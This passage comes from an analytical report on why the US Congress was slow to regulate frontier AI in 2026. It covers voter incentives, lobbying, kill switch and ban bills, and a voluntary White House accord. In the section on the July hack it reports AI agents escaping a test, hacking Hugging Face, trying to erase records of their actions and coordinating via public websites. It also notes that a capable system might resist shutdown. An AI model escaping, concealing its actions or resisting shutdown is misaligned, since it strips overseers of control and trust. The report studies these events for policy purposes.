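Politicians are already acting on a broader reading of the result. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, calling the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". A Republican lobbyist told them that the slogan "beat China" had not resonated at all where the party needed it. Even if Casar and the lobbyist exaggerate AI's part in the result, their belief could change what Congress does, because members respond to what they think voters will punish.

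### Why popular rules can still stall

Voters tend to reward politicians for dealing with disasters more than for preventing them. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage, yet the government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparation.

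Sean Gailmard and John Patty have since argued that such voters may not be foolish, because they can't easily tell a useful precaution from a waste of money. AI precautions are even harder to judge. When a hurricane hits a town with good flood defences, people can still see what the defences were for, but if an AI law prevented a catastrophe, people would see only the law's costs. The politicians who passed it might look like alarmists. Voters also couldn't reward disaster relief after a catastrophe that caused human extinction.

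The comparison has limits because Healy and Malhotra studied spending that most voters never heard about, while people who have followed a year of AI-enabled cyberattacks may notice a safety law. A politician who signed one could also campaign on it. Rutinel made Colorado's AI law central to his successful run for Congress.

Politicians can also be wrong about what voters want. In 2012 and 2014 David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues, and compared the answers with estimates from large public surveys. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and on some issues Republicans were off by more than 20 percentage points. One likely reason is that conservative citizens contacted them more. A later study of 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland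 found the same bias.

Aides may not correct the error. In the survey by Hertel-Fernandez and his co-authors, they also misjudged opinion in their own districts and states, and those who relied more on business groups did worse. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found that lobbyists, civil servants and other unelected professionals misjudged public opinion too. These professionals mostly assumed that the public agreed with them, and their mistakes did not lean consistently left or right.

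An aide who thinks AI rules are premature will therefore probably assume that voters agree, and an office that hears often from technology firms may never discover the mistake. None of these studies asked about AI, so we don't know how badly offices misjudged voters' views on it. The error has surely shrunk since September 2026, when the polls became front-page news. Members could now make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone who voted against a data centre wants to ban superintelligence.

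### Before and after the election

Super PACs can't explain slow regulation in the first 26 of the 42 months since the extinction statement, because they hadn't started spending on AI. Their threats could have kept members of Congress quiet for the following year or so, but in the same period Republican divisions also defeated a push for preemption, and the president opposed binding rules. Ordinary lobbying started earlier and probably did more to weaken bills than to delay them. California and New York both passed frontier safety laws despite heavy lobbying, but the laws were milder than those first proposed.

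British law strictly limits what candidates and outside groups can spend on elections. Britain has no equivalent of Leading the Future, yet its government still abandoned a popular bill. Companies lobbied there too, but voters gave ministers little reason to resist. Before autumn 2026, waiting did not hurt politicians politically in either country, and the low priority voters gave AI regulation explains this better than money does. It does not explain why particular leaders chose to wait.

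The threats should be less effective since November, because Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and its largest general-election bet lost. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of AI money, according to NDTV Profit. Although the network intends to spend again in 2028 and can still lobby quietly for weaker rules, fear of super PACs will be a poor excuse if Congress passes nothing on frontier AI in 2027.

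Voters may not force Congress to act on catastrophic risk either. Members could satisfy much of the public's anger about AI by making data centres pay for their own electricity, protecting children from chatbots and helping people who lose their jobs. These measures are easier to explain in a campaign advertisement than an audit of a model that nobody outside its developer has seen.

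## What did lawmakers do after the warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026 dozens of members of Congress called for action on AI, including some who rarely spoke about it. By early December Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI. These months are a rough natural test of the three explanations, because the warnings became hard to miss while the president, the leaders of Congress and its rules stayed the same. Members changed what they said within days, but their leaders hardly changed what they put to a vote.

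Three months is a short time for any legislature, and an election campaign filled much of it. We also can't tell what Congress would have done without the warnings. The lack of a law is therefore only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. Which lawmakers changed position, and what reasons the others gave for not doing so, is more useful evidence.

### From a hack in July to a briefing in September

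On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports that the agents had also tried to erase records of their actions. Anthropic later reported a similar scare. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes much of what followed.

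| Date (2026) | Warning or disclosure | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the hack | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce a "kill switch" bill two days later |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases its new model, Astra | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns and colleagues back him; OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Dozens of members call for action |
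| 12 September | Amodei urges companies to slow down; Altman and Musk agree | Schumer demands a classified briefing for all senators two days later |
| 16 September | Hinton briefs members of Congress | One senator blocks a different kill switch bill |
| 29 September | – | Trump and six executives sign a voluntary accord; Senate talks are at a standstill |

Jacob Coxon resigned and gave up his equity after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his post he said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who was still at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* took the warnings seriously, partly because insiders see models that nobody else has seen,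 but also called them vague and impossible to validate. A legislator who read about Coxon therefore learned that insiders were afraid, but not necessarily how people could lose control of an AI system.

Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private, bipartisan briefing where Geoffrey Hinton spoke alongside Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. Asked how long lawmakers had, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."

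Only one Republican senator attended Sanders's meeting, according to HuffPost Greece, which cites NBC. Republicans controlled the Senate's agenda, so the clearest explanation of the risk offered that month mostly didn't reach the party that could have scheduled a vote. Some Republicans may have stayed away because Sanders was the host, and they could have learned the same things elsewhere. Their absence doesn't show whether they were uninterested, unconvinced or afraid of annoying the president.

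### Who spoke up, and what they had learned

Rozen of Reuters reported two days after Coxon's post that it had drawn a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff. Democrats led the reaction, including Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. A smaller group of Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz went on the television programme *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

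This is a big change from the end of 2025, when a search of public statements found about 11 members who were clearly concerned about AI safety. The two counts measure different things, though, because a member can demand action on AI without believing it could cause extinction. Moran, for example, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking, according to Solender.

If ignorance was keeping members quiet, we would expect more of them to speak up once they heard the warning, and they did. But many did so within three days, too soon for most of them to have studied the argument. Some had probably been worried already and felt safer saying so once their colleagues had. Others may have trusted the insiders' judgement, or noticed that the story was getting heavy news coverage eight weeks before an election.

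Changes to bills are better evidence of learning than statements. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI self-improvement (Lau and colleagues, citing Politico). Hinton and OpenAI had both warned about that process in September, and someone in or near Trahan's office had evidently understood the mechanism they described as well as their alarm. Don Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides also launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. The caucus is a serious effort to learn, but its more than two dozen members make up only about 6% of the House.

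Other members wrote to OpenAI. Josh Hawley asked for details of the Hugging Face attack, and Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that the company's agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate. Such letters suggest that members knew what information they lacked. At a Senate hearing on rogue agents that autumn, one senator said the country's inability to protect itself from them should frighten people, according to The New York Sun's *‘We Are So Far Behind’*.

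### A ban and a kill switch

The two strictest proposals that members discussed in September predated Coxon's post. Their sponsors were responding to the summer's incidents or had already been worried before them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The ban would extend to systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Depending on the exact wording, that could include systems well short of superintelligence.

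Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Casar hadn't released the bill's full text at the time, but Common Dreams reports that they introduced it later in September. A ban had no chance of passing because Republican leaders in Congress opposed even a pause, so the bill's main use was to show other politicians that a colleague was willing to propose one.

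The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

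Lieu and Moran presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have applied to that attack. The bill requires companies to report only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems they offer to others. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and were using an unreleased model. The testing exemption makes sense because companies provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, but it should end when a system gets out of the test.

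A shutdown requirement also depends on the switch working, and a capable system might resist it. Lieu seems to know this. He told CNN that if people couldn't turn off rogue systems, "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait for the apocalypse. His bill is therefore not a complete answer to the danger that Hinton described, but it would still be worth having for weaker systems, which are the only ones that exist today. A company that has to keep a working switch may also discover early that it can't.

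Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* says the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. That is much milder than a permanent loss of control, so a House member could support the bill without expecting one.

Some opponents had clearly read it. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who doubted that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also feared that companies would do only what the law required instead of competing on safety. These objections concern the remedy, so telling Thierer more about the attack wouldn't answer them.

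### Why nothing reached a vote

When Coxon resigned, the House had only four working days left before the election. It met in the week of 14 September and then broke for six weeks. The minority couldn't force a vote with a discharge petition, because a bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee, and the House had barely met since July.

But leaders still chose how to use the time they had, and both chambers could find time for the part of the AI debate that affected voters' electricity costs. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of those four days for a bill on data centres. He warned CNN that an emergency session on AI would lose the race with China, which was also his reason for opposing a moratorium. On 9 November, after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres,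 according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

On 16 September, the day of Hinton's briefing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. This is the quickest route available in the Senate, as a bill can pass without a roll-call vote if nobody objects. The act would require advanced models sold in America to have a kill switch, which the companies would control. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterwards too.

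Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Kennedy had just described how self-improving AI might escape human control, so he understood at least the outline of the argument. Paul may have understood it too. He objected that the bill was too broad, but he also said that Congress needed to learn more, which is close to admitting ignorance.

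Paul's disagreement constrained the other 99 senators only because Kennedy had to use a procedure that any single senator could stop. John Thune, the majority leader, could have given the bill floor time, and it would then have needed 60 votes.

Thune's own position is harder to explain. He had been working on a bill about AI's catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, since before the summer's incidents, and he decided what the Senate debated. Yet a week after Coxon's post, he told reporters that "we'll see" whether the bill "gets any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His deputy, John Barrasso, said that no solution was ready for a vote and that the Senate had other priorities. Several Republican senators said their party's policy lunch that day included no in-depth discussion of AI regulation.

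Cruz chaired the committee that would have handled the bill. By the end of September, he and Klobuchar said that talks were at a standstill. Cruz was "frustrated" and told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee couldn't amend and vote on a bill until after the election because the parties hadn't agreed on one. Republicans had a majority on the committee, so he could have advanced a bill without Democrats, but it would then have lacked the 60 votes it needed on the Senate floor. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed light-touch regulation and didn't want a weak federal standard to override state laws.

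So the Republican leaders who didn't schedule a vote may have disagreed with the bills, obeyed the president, or been waiting for the election. Ignorance of the warnings probably doesn't explain their inaction, since all of them had discussed the subject in public. Two pieces of evidence help a little in choosing among the other three explanations.

The first is Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire and had little to fear from Trump or from voters. If political constraints were silencing Republicans, he should have spoken more freely than the others. He did reject Trump's description of the alarm as a "hoax", but he still thought that regulation should start with industry and that Congress could later write some of the industry's rules into law. He is only one senator, but in his case disagreement about the remedy remained when most of the political pressure was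 gone.

If leaders had only been waiting for the election, they could have acted in the weeks after it, but they didn't. Losing control of Congress may have given them new reasons to hold back, though. Trump also opposed strict rules throughout the period, so it's impossible to tell from these months how much of the delay his opposition caused.

Democrats may also have been waiting, since many spoke of AI as something to tackle in 2027 if they won. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called the problem "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted regulation. But his party was divided between those who wanted a ban and a pause and those who preferred safety reviews and mandatory reports.

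### The White House Accord

The president acted faster than Congress. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump signed the four-layer White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

1. Controls inside each company to monitor what its models can do, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
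2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". When asked about tougher rules, he said that the chief executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Johnson was at the lunch.

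The accord's obvious weakness is that the auditors report to the company's own board, so a frightening result might never reach the government. But the president, who had dismissed the alarm two weeks earlier, now endorsed independent audits. He may have learned something, or he may have wanted to calm voters and head off a stricter law. The companies had their own reasons to prefer promises to penalties. Disagreement about whether rules should be binding explains the accord better than ignorance does, because people had to know about the danger to write an auditing scheme for it.

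The document also makes possible a simple test of whether concern about China explains slow regulation. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that the document allows for its measures to become laws or regulations later. Trump and six leading companies have already accepted the substance of those measures, so they couldn't easily object that a law with the same four layers would hand victory to China. If such a bill also stalled, the more likely cause would be opposition to enforcement itself or the dispute over state laws.

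The White House was less open with Congress. In early August the government had introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, but by mid-September outsiders still didn't know exactly what it involved. On 6 October Democrats were still asking about an AI framework that the administration hadn't published (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Members who can't get the information they want are ignorant because of a constraint, and another briefing from a campaign group won't help them.

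### Brussels, London and the states

The European Commission could act that autumn without a new law because its powers over model makers had taken effect in August. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had written to OpenAI two months earlier, but a company can answer a senator's letter vaguely until a committee issues a subpoena, whereas the Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information.

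Britain is the closest comparison to the United States, because its ministers heard the same warnings and faced no filibuster or veto. By December Andy Burnham had given his own warning and planned an international agreement, but had announced no bill on frontier models. As in Washington, there was more talk but no statute, which suggests that American procedure isn't the only thing that slows such laws, though British ministers also had only three months to act.

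American states had little chance to respond because most of their legislatures don't sit in the autumn. California's legislature finished its two-year session on 31 August, so the AI laws that Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 had passed before Coxon wrote his post. State lawmakers were already worried, or had been persuaded by earlier versions of the same evidence. The states may be quicker in 2027. Democrats gained six governorships in November and full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think that states could move faster than Congress.

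### December

By early December, lawmakers were circulating several bills and drafts, some bipartisan. AP lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and kill switches among the leading ideas. Most of these had appeared in bills or drafts before September. The warnings increased support for them, but lawmakers still had not agreed on which should come first.

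Some members thought waiting for the new Congress was a mistake. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said in late November that action "can't wait until 2027", after the head of AI at Meta warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems. Sanders called on the government to treat AI development as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development. The campaign had a budget of more than $1 million and was modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Nat Purser, who campaigns for mandatory audits, was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year before, because the public was paying attention and states were passing their own laws.

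Senators who would have to write a federal law made similar promises about January. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked his party's next leader for a "day one plan". He admitted there had been too little progress since Senate Democrats first convened technology leaders three years earlier, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Schumer's office said he was preparing comprehensive legislation with the incoming committee chairs. Cruz hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, although as chairman he had been unable to find it in this one.

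Lieu wanted the House to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended, but on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, where it had been since July. If it lapses on 3 January, he can introduce it again as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.
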